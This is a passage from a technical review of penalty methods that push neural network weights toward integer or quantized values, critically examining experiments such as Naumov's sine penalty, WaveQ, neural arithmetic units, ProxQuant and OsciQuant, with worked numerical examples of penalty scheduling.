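Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and weak weight decay has the same two phases. In the limit of small λ, the weights first follow the path they would have taken without the penalty, until they reach a connected set of task minima. After a time proportional to 1/λ, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces their size.

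In one experiment, a model saw half the entries of a 20 × 20 table of numbers with a simple hidden structure and had to fill in the rest. With λ = 0.001 (1/λ = 1,000), the model fitted the visible entries by about time 1 but recovered the missing ones only by about time 10,000.

This supports the idea that a weak penalty influences which good solution training reaches, but only locally. The drift can stop at a point where the penalty is lower than at neighbouring points on the connected set but higher than at points further along. An integer penalty would probably create many such stopping points because it rises and falls repeatedly along the set, whereas weight decay always pushes towards smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues prove their result only for weight decay. They also assume a smooth task loss and weights that stay bounded without the penalty, which rules out ReLU networks and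 classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, but they observed the same two phases in a small ReLU network.

### Naumov and colleagues' experiments

Naumov and colleagues tested penalty strength most directly, training with the penalty alone and rounding only at the end. They used a batch size of 256 to train two standard image classifiers: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90. The amplitude of their penalty corresponds to λ.

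The penalty's amplitude stayed fixed in some runs and changed every 30 passes in others, typically starting near 0.0001 and rising. After training, the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer were rounded, including the first and last layers, which many other methods leave alone. The signals passed between layers were not rounded.

The results in the tables are evidently accuracies, although they are labeled "error". The paper reports that its method causes almost no loss of accuracy, and the lowest CIFAR-10 figure, 10.20, is about the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

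| Bits | Final amplitude | CIFAR-10 accuracy, fixed amplitude | CIFAR-10 accuracy, changing amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 29.26% | 53.28% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 58.18% | 74.14% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 79.18% | 87.46% |
| 4 | 0.001 | not reported | 16.66% |
| 2 | 0.001 | not reported | 10.20% |

The ordinary network, trained without the penalty and not rounded, scored 84.72%, with a best value of 87.70%. On ImageNet the ordinary network scored 75.84%. With the sine penalty and 8 bits, accuracy was 1.29% at a final amplitude of 0.1, 69.02% at 0.01 and 75.77% at 0.001. With the hat penalty at 0.001, accuracy was 75.57%.

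Naumov and colleagues recommend a final amplitude between 0.001 and 0.01, and they recommend changing the amplitude during training rather than fixing it. An amplitude that rises to a given value keeps the penalty weaker for most of training than one fixed at that value, so its advantage may come partly from the lower average strength.

The score of 87.46% does not show that the penalty improved the network. The ordinary network's two figures differ by three points, and the paper gives representative runs instead of averages over several runs. The baseline was also weak. In the SinReQ paper, Elthakeb and colleagues report 93.5% for an unrounded ResNet-20 on the same data.

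### The missing comparison

In every series with more than one amplitude, accuracy rose as the penalty got weaker. The natural next test is to set the amplitude to zero, which means training normally, rounding to 8 bits and measuring the accuracy. Naumov and colleagues report no such result. Without it, their best figures show only that a weak penalty does little harm, not that it helps.

Other experiments suggest that rounding weights to 8 bits loses little accuracy even without a penalty. The white paper *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) found that ordinary rounding after training kept accuracy close to the original across a wide range of networks, provided that each channel had its own scale. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) rounded only the weights of a ResNet-50 to 8 bits, without a penalty or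 further training. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.16% to 75.83% with one scale per layer, and to 76.14% with one scale per channel.

Naumov and colleagues used one scale per layer and lost 0.07 points with the sine and 0.27 with the hat. Wu and colleagues lost 0.33 with the same kind of scale and no penalty. The sine may have reduced the loss by about a quarter of a point, but the two groups trained their networks separately, and a gap this small could easily be chance. At 8 bits on ImageNet, then, the penalty has almost nothing left to improve. Plain rounding is less certain to work on Naumov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for which a comparison without the penalty is still missing.

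A penalty would be more useful at 4 or 2 bits, where plain rounding greatly reduces accuracy, but Naumov and colleagues' networks failed at those bit widths. The researchers write that training succeeded at every bit width and that only the rounded networks were inaccurate.

Part of the reason may be that a penalty of the same amplitude pushes weights much less strongly on a coarse grid. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 0.5. At an amplitude of 0.001, the penalty's largest slope is 0.80 with 8 bits but only 0.044 with 4. The 4-bit grid is also about 18 times coarser, so the weaker push has to move the weights about 18 times as far. The failure at 4 bits is therefore not good evidence against stronger penalties on coarse grids, and the paper's tables don't cover those.

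The 8-bit penalty has the opposite problem. In the same layer, an amplitude of 0.001 adds a curvature of about 1,270 at each grid point, so weights can settle there only if the step size is below about 0.0016. At an amplitude of 0.1, the step size must be below about 0.000016, which is far smaller than usual for such networks. Overshooting is therefore a likely cause of the collapse to 1.29% on ImageNet.

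### Choosing λ

The same λ can have very different effects in different papers, because some sum the penalty over the weights and others average it. Averaging over N weights divides the push on each weight by N. Naumov and colleagues use a sum, while Choi and colleagues average over the whole network. The SinReQ paper's formula is a sum, but its algorithm averages within each layer and then adds the layer averages. Its λ is between 0.5 and 10, compared with 0.001 for Naumov and colleagues, but in a layer of 36,864 weights, an average with λ = 10 is equivalent to a sum with λ = 0.00027.

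Averaging the penalty within each layer also pushes weights harder in smaller layers. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, and its largest layers have 36,864. With the same λ and grid spacing for all layers, the penalty pushes each weight in the first layer 85 times as hard as each weight in the largest layers. This is an odd default because the first layer is often among the most sensitive to rounding. A plain sum avoids the problem and lets λ be used directly in the curvature condition a ≥ 2π²λ, which applies to individual weights.

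The WaveQ paper recommends choosing λ so that the task loss and the penalty are about the same size. This prevents gross mistakes, such as forgetting to average, but it compares the wrong quantities, because gradient descent depends on the gradients of the two terms rather than their values. For example, adding 100 to the task loss would change the λ that the rule gives without changing the best weights or the path of training.

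Naumov and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result breaks this rule by a wide margin. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and the sine penalty averages about 0.5 per weight, before scaling, when the weights are scattered across many grid points. At an amplitude of 0.001, the total penalty would be around 135, while the usual task loss for ten classes is 2.3 when the network is guessing. The network could still learn because each weight is affected only by its own small share of the total.

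It makes more sense to compare the typical slope of the penalty on a weight with that of the task loss, layer by layer, but even this gives only a starting value for λ, the penalty's strength. Madsen and Johansen used a λ of 10 for networks with their multiplication unit and 0.01 for networks with their addition unit, although the penalty has the same form in both and they trained both with Adam. The final value has to come from trying several, including zero, and measuring accuracy on held-out data after rounding the weights.

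### The gap that rounding has to close

A weak penalty leaves some distance between the weights and the integers, called the rounding gap. The task loss during training does not reflect this gap because training uses the unrounded weights.

Changing the target in the two-weight example from 1 to 1.4 makes the gap visible:

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1.4)²

Now no integer pair fits perfectly. The best ones add up to 1 and have a task loss of 0.16. With λ = 0.01, weights that start at (0.70, 0.71) separate and settle near (0.19, 1.19), where the task loss is only 0.0002. Rounding gives (0, 1) and raises the loss to 0.16. The penalty has led to one of the best integer pairs, but the loss before rounding does not indicate how much rounding will raise it.

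A stronger penalty can also change which integers the weights round to. With λ = 0.1, the weights from the same start stay together and stop near (0.78, 0.78). They round to (1, 1), with a task loss of 0.36. The weights separate only if λ is below about 0.064, which leaves each weight at least 0.16 from an integer, so no constant λ brings them from this start close to a good pair of integers.

Much later compression work avoids the gap with straight-through estimation, so that the task loss already reflects the rounding. The penalty then only helps the hidden continuous weights settle. Chikin, Solodskikh and Zhelavskaya, in *Explicit Model Size Control and Relaxation*, describe sine and squared-distance penalties as a way to make such training converge faster to the grid. On ResNet-20 at 4 bits, rounded training in the SinReQ paper reached 90.16% accuracy without the penalty and 91.20% with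 it, whereas Naumov and colleagues' penalty alone gave 16.66%. The baselines differ, but by far too little to explain the lower result.

The choice of λ also matters less in this kind of training. Choi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with weights limited to two values and λ fixed at 0.05, 0.5 or 5. When the signals between layers had the same precision, accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across this hundredfold range, and no λ was consistently best. In the run they plot with a fixed λ, the squared distance to the grid stopped falling and later rose, so the hidden weights never fully settled.

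For interpretability, the average gap is too lenient a measure, because one misread weight can change the meaning of a formula. Madsen and Johansen report how far the worst weight in the network is from its nearest target. Over 100 runs, this distance averaged about 0.0000004 for multiplication and 0.00003 for addition. An ordinary linear network without a penalty also learned addition in every run, but its worst weight was typically 0.25 from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. A person who rounded the linear network's weights to read them could easily get the wrong sum.

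## Raising the penalty during training

Because a strong constant λ traps weights and a weak one leaves them short of the integers, many researchers raise λ during training. They first fit the task with little or no penalty, then raise λ until the weights are near the grid, round them, and test the network again. Naumov and colleagues follow this pattern by raising the penalty's amplitude in steps, and Pinto and Paquette do so by introducing their push toward 0 and 1 last.

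### Why the order matters

The one-weight example from the discussion of trapping shows the effect. The task loss is ½(w − 2.3)², the penalty is λ sin²(πw), the weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.05. In every row below, λ ends at 1, so the final loss function is the same.

| How λ gets to 1 | Where the weight stops | Integer after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the start | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 for 10 steps, then 1 | 1.06 | 1 |
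| 0 for 20 steps, then 1 | 2.01 | 2 |
| Steady rise over 50 steps | 1.06 | 1 |
| Steady rise over 100 steps | 2.01 | 2 |

Delaying the penalty works if the delay lasts until the weight has passed about 1.46, which takes 20 steps. Raising the penalty gradually works if the weight gets past the steep part of the penalty, around 1.25, while λ is still low. In the 50-step run, λ reaches 0.36 when the weight is at 1.21. The pulls from the task loss and the penalty cancel at that point, and the weight then falls back toward 1.

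The weight also has longer to move if λ rises exponentially rather than linearly. Suppose λ goes from 0.001 to 1. A constant penalty stops this weight near 1 when λ is roughly 0.33. A linear rise passes that level a third of the way through the rise, while an exponential one passes it 84% of the way through.

With one weight, a long delay gives the same result as ordinary rounding, the integer nearest to 2.3. Raising the penalty gradually can do better than rounding when weights interact. Take the two-weight task loss Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the weights and their best values, 2.45 and 1.3. Rounding to the nearest integers gives 2 and 1, with a loss of 0.43. The best integers are 3 and 1, with a loss of 0.23.

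If training first brings the weights to 2.45 and 1.3 and λ then jumps to 1, they go to 2 and 1. If λ rises slowly from zero, they go to 3 and 1, which is the better outcome. The sine penalty is nearly flat at 2.45 and steep at 1.3, so at first it mostly moves the second weight down. The task loss compensates by pushing the first weight up past 2.5, and the penalty then pushes it toward 3. A hat penalty pushes both weights equally hard, so they end at 2 and 1 however slowly λ rises. Even with the sine penalty, reaching 3 and 1 depends on the first weight being close to the midpoint between two integers.

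### WaveQ's three phases

WaveQ, the sine penalty with a learned grid spacing, has two strengths to schedule. One, λ_w, multiplies the sine term. The other, λ_β, multiplies the term that rewards a layer for using fewer bits. Elthakeb and colleagues divide training into three phases:

1. Both strengths start small, so training mostly reduces the task loss and the weights move freely.
2. Both strengths grow. The weights gather around grid points while each layer searches for a bit width.
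3. Once the bit widths have settled, training fixes them. λ_β decays, and λ_w stays high so that the weights finish settling.

The third phase needs a fixed grid because changing the bit width undoes earlier progress. In WaveQ's formula, a layer with β = 3 has grid points at multiples of 1/7, so the sine part of the penalty is zero for a weight at exactly 3/7. If β falls to 2, the grid points move to multiples of 1/3, and the sine part for that weight rises to 61% of its maximum.

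Elthakeb and colleagues compare the schedule to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random moves at first and smaller ones as a "temperature" falls. The resemblance is loose because WaveQ adds no randomness of its own, but in both methods the search can still move to a different solution early on.

Elthakeb and colleagues trained networks from scratch with fixed bit widths and plotted the paths of ten weights to show the effect of raising λ_w. With a constant λ_w, the weights stayed close to their starting values, which the paper attributes to the penalty dominating the task. With an exponentially rising λ_w, they crossed from one grid point's valley to another before settling. The paper shows these crossings on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, at 3, 4 and 5 bits.

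This matches the one-weight calculation, but ten plotted weights are weak evidence, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for the network with the constant λ_w. The comparison also changes two things at once, because a penalty that rises during training is also weak for most of it. A smaller constant λ_w might also have let the weights move, although it would probably have left them further from the grid.

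Another of the paper's experiments shows that the penalty hurts performance early in training. When Elthakeb and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image classifier, from scratch at 2 bits, the run with the penalty started behind the run without it, but later overtook it and finished about 6 percentage points ahead.

### WaveQ's accuracy

In the accuracy tests, WaveQ always worked together with DoReFa, the rounded-weight training method, so the penalty did not have to make the weights discrete on its own. These are the results at 3 bits:

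| Network and dataset | Unrounded | DoReFa alone | DoReFa with WaveQ | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | 74.53% | 65.13% | 73.65% | 63.44% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 81.57% | 92.52% | 80.28% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 78.78% | 93.18% | 78.56% |
| SVHN-8, SVHN | 96.47% | 81.45% | 95.32% | 79.36% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 57.1% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
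| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.1% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.8% | 58.3% | 60.4% | – |

I would not put much weight on the most striking figure, the 14.4-point gain on VGG-11. For the four small-dataset networks, DoReFa rounded only the weights, and three of them lost 11 to 16 points. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, it rounded both the weights and the signals between layers, yet ResNet-18 lost only 2.2 points. DoReFa therefore looks badly tuned on the small datasets, which would leave an unusually large loss for any addition to recover. Elthakeb and colleagues used the versions of DoReFa and WRPN built into Intel's Distiller software and acknowledge that the results may differ from those in the original papers.

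On ImageNet at 3 bits, WaveQ beat the best rival method by 0.2 points on both AlexNet and ResNet-18. It led by 2.1 points on MobileNet-V2, but the only rival listed for that network was plain DoReFa, and WaveQ's result was still 11 points below the unrounded network. At 4 bits, its leads were between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Learned bit widths, averaging 3.57 to 3.95 bits per weight, raised accuracy by another 0.2 to 0.4 points over a fixed 4 bits. Removing one bit from a single layer then lowered accuracy by an average of 0.44 points in AlexNet and 0.24 in ResNet-18, so the widths learned in the second phase seem reasonable. But none of these results compares a rising λ_w with a constant one, so they are weak evidence of how much the schedule contributes.

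### A timed warm-up for exact arithmetic

Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because a network either learns the rule or doesn't. In Madsen and Johansen's main task, the network receives 100 numbers and must add up two overlapping groups of 25, then add, subtract or multiply the two sums. The training inputs lie between 1 and 2 and the test inputs between 2 and 6, so a rough fit to the training range usually fails the test. A run counts as successful if its test error is below that of a network whose first-layer weights are all off by 0.00001.

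The Neural Addition Unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. In the Neural Multiplication Unit, each input z with weight w contributes the factor

wz + 1 − w

The factor is z when w = 1. When w = 0 it is 1, which leaves the product unchanged. For values of w in between, the factor has no simple meaning. For example, an input of 4 with a weight of 0.5 multiplies the result by 2.5.

The penalty is the average of min(|w|, 1 − |w|) over each layer's weights. Its strength at step t is

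λ(t) = λ̂ · max(min((t − start)/(end − start), 1), 0)

which is zero until the start step, rises in a straight line to λ̂ at the end step, and stays there. For multiplication, the rise runs from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000, with λ̂ = 10, so λ is 5 at step 1,500,000. For addition and subtraction, it runs from step 5,000 to step 50,000, with λ̂ = 0.01.

Madsen and Johansen delay the penalty so that early training can move each weight to the correct side of 0.5, or of −0.5 for a negative weight. Weights in the multiplication unit start around 0.5 to avoid favouring either including an input or leaving it out. A penalty active from the first step would push each weight toward whichever integer it started slightly closer to, before the data had much influence.

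In 100 runs per operation, the multiplication network succeeded in 98% and the addition and subtraction networks in 100%. The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), an older design without the penalty, succeeded in 0% of runs for multiplication and 14% each for addition and subtraction. The designs differ in several ways, so Madsen and Johansen also removed the penalty from their own multiplication network, with 50 runs for each setting. Removing it did no harm with two hidden units, but with more, the network failed immediately. Extra units probably give the network many ways to fit the training range, most of which don't work outside it, so there are more solutions for the penalty to narrow down.

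In the same experiment, the network oddly did better when Madsen and Johansen removed both the penalty and the clamp on the weights than when they removed only the penalty, though it still succeeded less often and more slowly. They conclude that neither constraint is critical to the success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the immediate failures.

The timing of success differs between operations. Half of the successful multiplication runs met the standard only after about step 1,400,000, some 400,000 steps after the penalty began, which suggests that the penalty usually brought them up to the standard. For subtraction, the median was step 5,000, when the penalty began, so about half of the successful runs had already met the standard without it.

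In the successful subtraction runs, the weight farthest from its nearest target was off by 0.066 on average, about 2,000 times the distance in the addition runs. The network can subtract correctly with fractional weights, for example when two hidden units each compute the full difference and the output takes half of each. A minority of runs that stayed in such an arrangement may explain the high average. Correct output doesn't guarantee readable weights, so a user who wanted them would have to check the weights directly.

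Fitting first can also lead to a solution with no good integers nearby. In another experiment, a network had to read handwritten digits and multiply them. Madsen and Johansen found that the digit reader could output 81 for a 9, and the multiplication unit could then use a weight of 0.1:

0.1 · 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9

The network's answer is right, but the penalty would push a weight of 0.1 to its nearest target, 0, and the unit would then ignore the digit. A second penalty, on the digit reader's output, is meant to prevent this. Only delaying the first penalty would not have helped, because the network can learn the trick during the delay.

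### A loss threshold in iNALU

Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020), in *iNALU*, tie the penalty to the training loss instead. Their module, an improved NALU, builds each weight from two hidden parameters:

w = tanh(p) · σ(q)

The first factor lies between −1 and 1, and the second, the sigmoid function, between 0 and 1. The penalty applies to the hidden parameters. For each one, written θ, it equals

max(1 − |θ|/20, 0)

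This penalty is highest at θ = 0 and falls to zero at −20 and 20, so it pushes every hidden parameter away from zero. As p and q grow in magnitude, tanh(p) approaches −1 or 1 and σ(q) approaches 0 or 1, so w approaches −1, 0 or 1. The same penalty applies to the gate that chooses between the module's sum and product paths.

In another form of trapping, parameters that are slightly negative or slightly positive when the penalty is switched on tend to move far from zero in the same direction. Schlör and colleagues warn that the penalty can therefore push against the task loss, depending on the starting values. They apply it only after 10 passes through the data (10,000 steps), and only while the training loss is below 1.

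They give one example, a network learning to sum some of its inputs:

| Stage | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes, no penalty yet | 5.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.46 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 more passes without the penalty | 8.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.76 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 more passes with the penalty | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Without the penalty, the network improved on inputs within the training range while becoming about 2,000 times worse on inputs outside it. These errors probably come from the product path. If the gate is not fully closed, a product of many inputs, each raised to some leftover power, is added to the sum, and this product can become very large outside the training range. The penalty closes the gate and moves the leftover powers to exact values. This result comes from only one example, and the paper's larger experiments test the penalty together with several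 other changes.

One of those changes is a restart, which gives all the weights new random values. The program restarts a run if, at a check made every 10 passes, the loss is still high and has stopped improving. Without restarts, a run that never fits the task would stay stuck, and the threshold would keep it from ever receiving the penalty. Some division runs still failed after nine restarts.

*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* later tested both designs under the same conditions, with 25 runs for each of nine input ranges. On sums of two inputs, the addition unit and iNALU succeeded in every run. With eight irrelevant inputs added, iNALU did reasonably well only on the larger ranges, and the addition unit failed only when the inputs lay between 1.1 and 1.2 or between −1.2 and −1.1. Inputs in these ranges hardly differ relative to their size, so many wrong combinations of weights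 predict nearly the right sum. The penalty may well push the weights to one of these combinations before the data have determined the right one.

### Discrete coefficients in matrix multiplication

Searches for faster ways to multiply matrices use a similar penalty to get exact answers. A method that uses R multiplications corresponds to R terms, each built from three lists of coefficients u, v and w, whose sum must reproduce a fixed table of numbers T. A program can look for the coefficients by gradient descent on

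‖T − Σ u ⊗ v ⊗ w‖²

where u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the table of all products of one entry from each list. A loss very close to zero gives only an approximate method. If the coefficients are integers, a computer can check every entry exactly.

*Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) describes a network trained without any push toward integers. It learned to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications, but its coefficients were far from integers, even after further numerical refinement. Mathematicians have long known Laderman's integer method, which also uses 23 multiplications, but the loss did not favour it over the many equivalent methods. Proving that the learned method is exact with fractional coefficients would mean finding suitable fractions and checking 729 equations.

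AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests select the best versions. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the starting program could be as simple as Adam minimising the reconstruction error, and one of AlphaEvolve's additions to the loss was a set of penalty terms that favour discrete coefficients. The resulting programs matched the best known methods for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on them for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice.

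It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to this success. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also changed the optimiser, the initial weights and the search over training settings, in a sequence of 15 modifications. A flawed schedule is less dangerous here than in an ordinary network because the solution can be checked exactly. If the penalty traps the coefficients at the wrong values, the equations don't hold and the search can start again.

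### Choosing when to start

A fixed start step is easy to program, but choosing it requires knowing how long the task takes to learn. Madsen and Johansen chose their start and end steps from the time their networks took to converge, and the start for multiplication came 200 times later than for addition. A start step that suits one operation could be far too early for another, or for the same operation with a different step size or input range.

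A loss threshold adapts to the speed of learning, but its effect depends on the units of the output. With squared error, measuring the output in thousandths instead of whole units multiplies the loss by a million, so a threshold of 1 might never allow the penalty to start. If both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.2, however, their sum is at most 0.4, and a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of at most 0.16. The threshold would then be met from the start, and only the 10-pass wait would delay the penalty.

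Shin and colleagues, the structural engineers who used a sine penalty to choose bar sizes, use a ratio without units to decide when to switch it on. Their program already penalizes designs that exceed limits on stress and movement. It adds the sine penalty when the ratio of this constraint penalty to the main objective falls below a chosen tolerance. The sine penalty starts out equal in size to the constraint penalty, and the program multiplies the sine penalty's strength by 5 in each later round.

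The right tolerance still depended on the problem. For the three-bar frame, starting the penalty at a tolerance of 0.5 was too early, but 0.1 worked. Waiting until 0.01 gave the same design but took 13 rounds instead of 11. For the ten-bar frame, 0.01 was too early, but 0.001 worked. Starting at 0.01 produced a 5,103-pound design, heavier than the 5,078-pound design from an existing rounding method. Shin and colleagues advise starting the penalty very close to the continuous solution when there are many variables or the allowed values are close together, and both conditions are common in neural networks.

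WaveQ computes both penalty strengths from a formula over training steps, so the timing of its phases seems to be set in advance, even though the third phase is supposed to begin after the bit widths settle. As with a fixed start step, the risk is that a layer still changing its bit width when the third phase begins will keep whatever width it has at that moment.

All these triggers act on the whole network at once, although different weights may settle at different times. A weight that matters only for rare examples can still be unsettled when the average loss is low. Starting later helps, but it doesn't guarantee that every weight has settled.

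### Step size, Adam and the final test

A rising λ also lowers the largest safe step size. The step size is usually reduced late in training, which suits a rising sine penalty as long as the step size stays below this limit. If it shrinks too early, the weights may not have time to reach the grid.

Adam largely cancels λ once the task's slopes have faded, so a gradual rise in λ can act more like a sudden one. Arithmetic tasks are especially prone to this because their data contain no noise, and an exact fit makes the slopes vanish on every batch. If a subtraction run has already fitted the data, the penalty could start moving weights at nearly full speed long before λ reaches its final value. The gradual rise would work more as intended in a run that has not yet fitted the data.

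After the penalty has been raised, the network's weights still need to be rounded and the network tested again. If the nearest listed sizes break the design's limits, Shin and colleagues' program increases the constraint penalty's strength tenfold, which takes the design back toward an earlier stage. It then computes a new starting strength for the sine penalty and tries again. Someone training a network could similarly return to a copy saved before the penalty was applied and raise λ later or more slowly.

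The choice of test data matters as much as the rounding. In Schlör and colleagues' example, the network without the penalty had an error below 0.0001 on its training range, and its failure to learn addition was apparent only on inputs outside that range.

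## Other routes to discrete weights

No schedule for λ removes every weakness of an integer penalty. Training still computes the task loss with unrounded weights, and a weight can still settle at the wrong integer. Some researchers have changed how training computes weight updates, and others have changed the shape of the penalty. Researchers who want readable programs sometimes leave the weights continuous and look for discreteness elsewhere in the network.

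### Computing with rounded weights

In straight-through estimation, the update for a hidden continuous weight w with rounded value Q(w) is

new w = w − η · L′(Q(w))

Straight-through estimation computes the gradient at the rounded weight and uses it to update the hidden weight. The task loss is flat in the hidden weight except where rounding makes it jump, so true gradient descent would not move the weight. Straight-through estimation therefore treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. This biases the gradient but leaves no rounding gap.

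*ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) gives a small example in which the bias makes straight-through estimation fail. A weight may be −1 or 1, and the task loss is either |w + 0.5| − 0.5 or |w − 0.5| − 0.5. The best choice is −1 for the first loss and 1 for the second. Both losses have a slope of −1 at w = −1 and a slope of 1 at w = 1, and straight-through estimation computes slopes only at these two points. It therefore behaves identically on the two losses and must fail on at least one.

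While the hidden weight is positive, the slope pushes it down, and once it turns negative, the slope pushes it back up, so the two-valued weight never settles on −1 or 1. Bai and colleagues prove that two-valued training of this kind stays at a set of signs only if, for every weight with a nonzero slope, the task loss would fall further if the weight moved beyond −1 or 1, away from zero. A bowl-shaped loss whose minimum lies between −1 and 1 has no such set of signs. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 this way, the signs of its weights never settled.

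### Oscillation between two integers

*Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan, 2025) studies the same behaviour in a model with one weight, an input of 1 and a target output of 0.75. The loss is ½(Q(w) − 0.75)², where Q(w) is the rounded weight. Its slope with respect to Q(w) is −0.75 when the weight rounds to 0 and 0.25 when it rounds to 1.

With a step size of 0.1, a hidden weight that starts at 0.46 moves to 0.535, 0.51, 0.485 and 0.56, then repeats those four values forever. It rounds to 0 at 0.485 and to 1 at the other three, so the rounded weight averages 0.75, exactly the target. But the finished network has to use either 0 or 1, and which one depends on when training stops.

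For an input x, the slope splits into two parts:

L′(Q(w)) = L′(w) − x²(w − Q(w))

The first part is the slope of the ordinary training loss. The second pushes the weight away from its nearest grid point and toward the midpoint between two grid points. In this model, straight-through estimation therefore includes an integer penalty with its sign reversed, because the second part is the negative of a squared-distance penalty's slope.

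Most earlier work treated oscillation as a defect and tried to damp it or freeze the oscillating weights. Wenshøj and colleagues argue that it is what makes the trained network robust to rounding. They tested this by adding only the second part to ordinary training, as a penalty that drives weights toward the midpoints, without rounding anything in the network's own computation. They call the method OsciQuant. These are average accuracies over five runs for a ResNet-18 that they pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained further on CIFAR-10:

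| Training method | Tested with 3 values | 3 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0% | 10.3% | 35.6% | 88.5% |
| Straight-through at 3 bits | 10.0% | 85.7% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| OsciQuant at 3 bits | 20.2% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 87.9% |

OsciQuant nearly matched straight-through estimation on the grid used in training and did far better on finer grids, where the straight-through network was not much better than guessing. The gap was smaller for a small image transformer trained at 3 bits and tested at 4, where OsciQuant scored 95.4% and straight-through estimation scored 86.7%.

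A weight midway between two grid points has the largest possible rounding error, so training has to find weights that tolerate errors of that size. This may explain the robustness even if the oscillation itself contributes nothing. The penalty causes both the oscillation and the clustering at midpoints, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

Neither effect helps someone who wants to interpret the weights. On a grid of three values, OsciQuant reached only 44.6% on ResNet-18 and 13.5% on the transformer, compared with 77.0% and 73.5% for straight-through estimation. If a network works equally well whichever way a weight rounds, the resulting integer carries little information.

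### Alternating task steps and grid steps

A proximal method takes an ordinary gradient step on the task loss alone and then moves the result toward the grid. The ProxQuant update is

new w = prox(w − η · L′(w))

where prox(u) is the value v that minimises

½(v − u)² + ηλR(v)

This second step balances staying close to u against lowering the penalty R. When the target values are −1 and 1, R is the weight's distance to the nearer target. The step then moves the weight toward that target by ηλ, or exactly onto it if the remaining distance is less than ηλ.

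Placing the weight exactly on the target prevents the overshooting caused by the hat penalty. In the earlier example with a flat task loss, η = 0.1 and λ = 1, gradient descent left the weight alternating between 0.03 and −0.07. The proximal step moves it from 0.13 to 0.03 and then to 0, where it stays.

ProxQuant also computes the slope of the task loss at the continuous weight, which distinguishes Bai and colleagues' two losses. Suppose the loss is |w + 0.5| − 0.5, the weight starts at 0.2, and λ starts small. The task loss pushes the weight down to −0.5, and once λ exceeds 1, the penalty pushes it to −1, the correct value. If λ exceeds 1 from the start, the weight goes to 1 instead. Proximal steps therefore do not remove traps, and ProxQuant still needs a schedule for λ. Bai and colleagues raise λ in proportion to the number of steps.

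The ProxQuant paper proves that the gradient of the combined loss shrinks toward zero when the task loss is smooth, the penalty is smoothed and λ is constant. Under these conditions training can't oscillate forever, but it can still settle on poor weights. A close relative of ProxQuant computes gradients after the step that moves weights toward the grid, but uses them to update separate hidden weights. The paper shows that this method can oscillate forever even when the task loss is just ½w².

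ProxQuant's gains over straight-through estimation were small. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of four ResNets with two-valued weights by 0.08 to 0.28 percentage points, but each method's results varied between runs by up to about the same amount. Its networks had about one percentage point more error than the unrounded ones.

An LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank text collection had a perplexity of 88.5 without rounding (lower perplexity means better next-word prediction). With every weight limited to −1 or 1, perplexity was 288.5 for ProxQuant and 372.2 for straight-through estimation. When each row of weights could have its own scale, so that its values were −α and α, perplexity was 106.2 for ProxQuant and 104.7 for straight-through estimation. Allowing each row its own scale therefore mattered far more than the choice of method. Fixed values probably affected the image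 classifiers less because their normalisation layers rescale the signals anyway.

### A penalty without hills

To avoid the hill in the middle of penalties like ProxQuant's, Jin and colleagues use a convex penalty made of straight pieces. For grid values 0, ±q₁, …, ±q_m it is

Ψ(w) = max over k of { a_k(|w| − q_k) + b_k }

The slopes a₀ < a₁ < … increase from one piece to the next, and the constants b_k make the pieces meet at the grid values. Belahcene and colleagues' Facets penalty has this form, with slopes of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

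Since the penalty only gets steeper away from zero, it adds no local minima to a convex task loss. In the example with task loss ½(w − 2.3)², the sine penalty left a weight at 0.12. With Facets slopes and λ between 0.1 and 0.15, the weight settles at exactly 2 from any starting point. At λ = 0.05 it stops at 2.15, and at λ = 0.2 it stops at 1.9. The convex penalty therefore removes the dependence on the starting point, but only a narrow range of λ is suitable.

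A standard proximal method has a further problem with this penalty. Training usually shrinks the step size over time, and the pull toward the grid shrinks with it, so the weights come loose from the grid just as training is finishing. Jin and colleagues therefore keep a hidden weight u that accumulates only the task's slopes:

new u = u − η · L′(w)

new w = prox(u), with strength λ · (sum of all step sizes so far)

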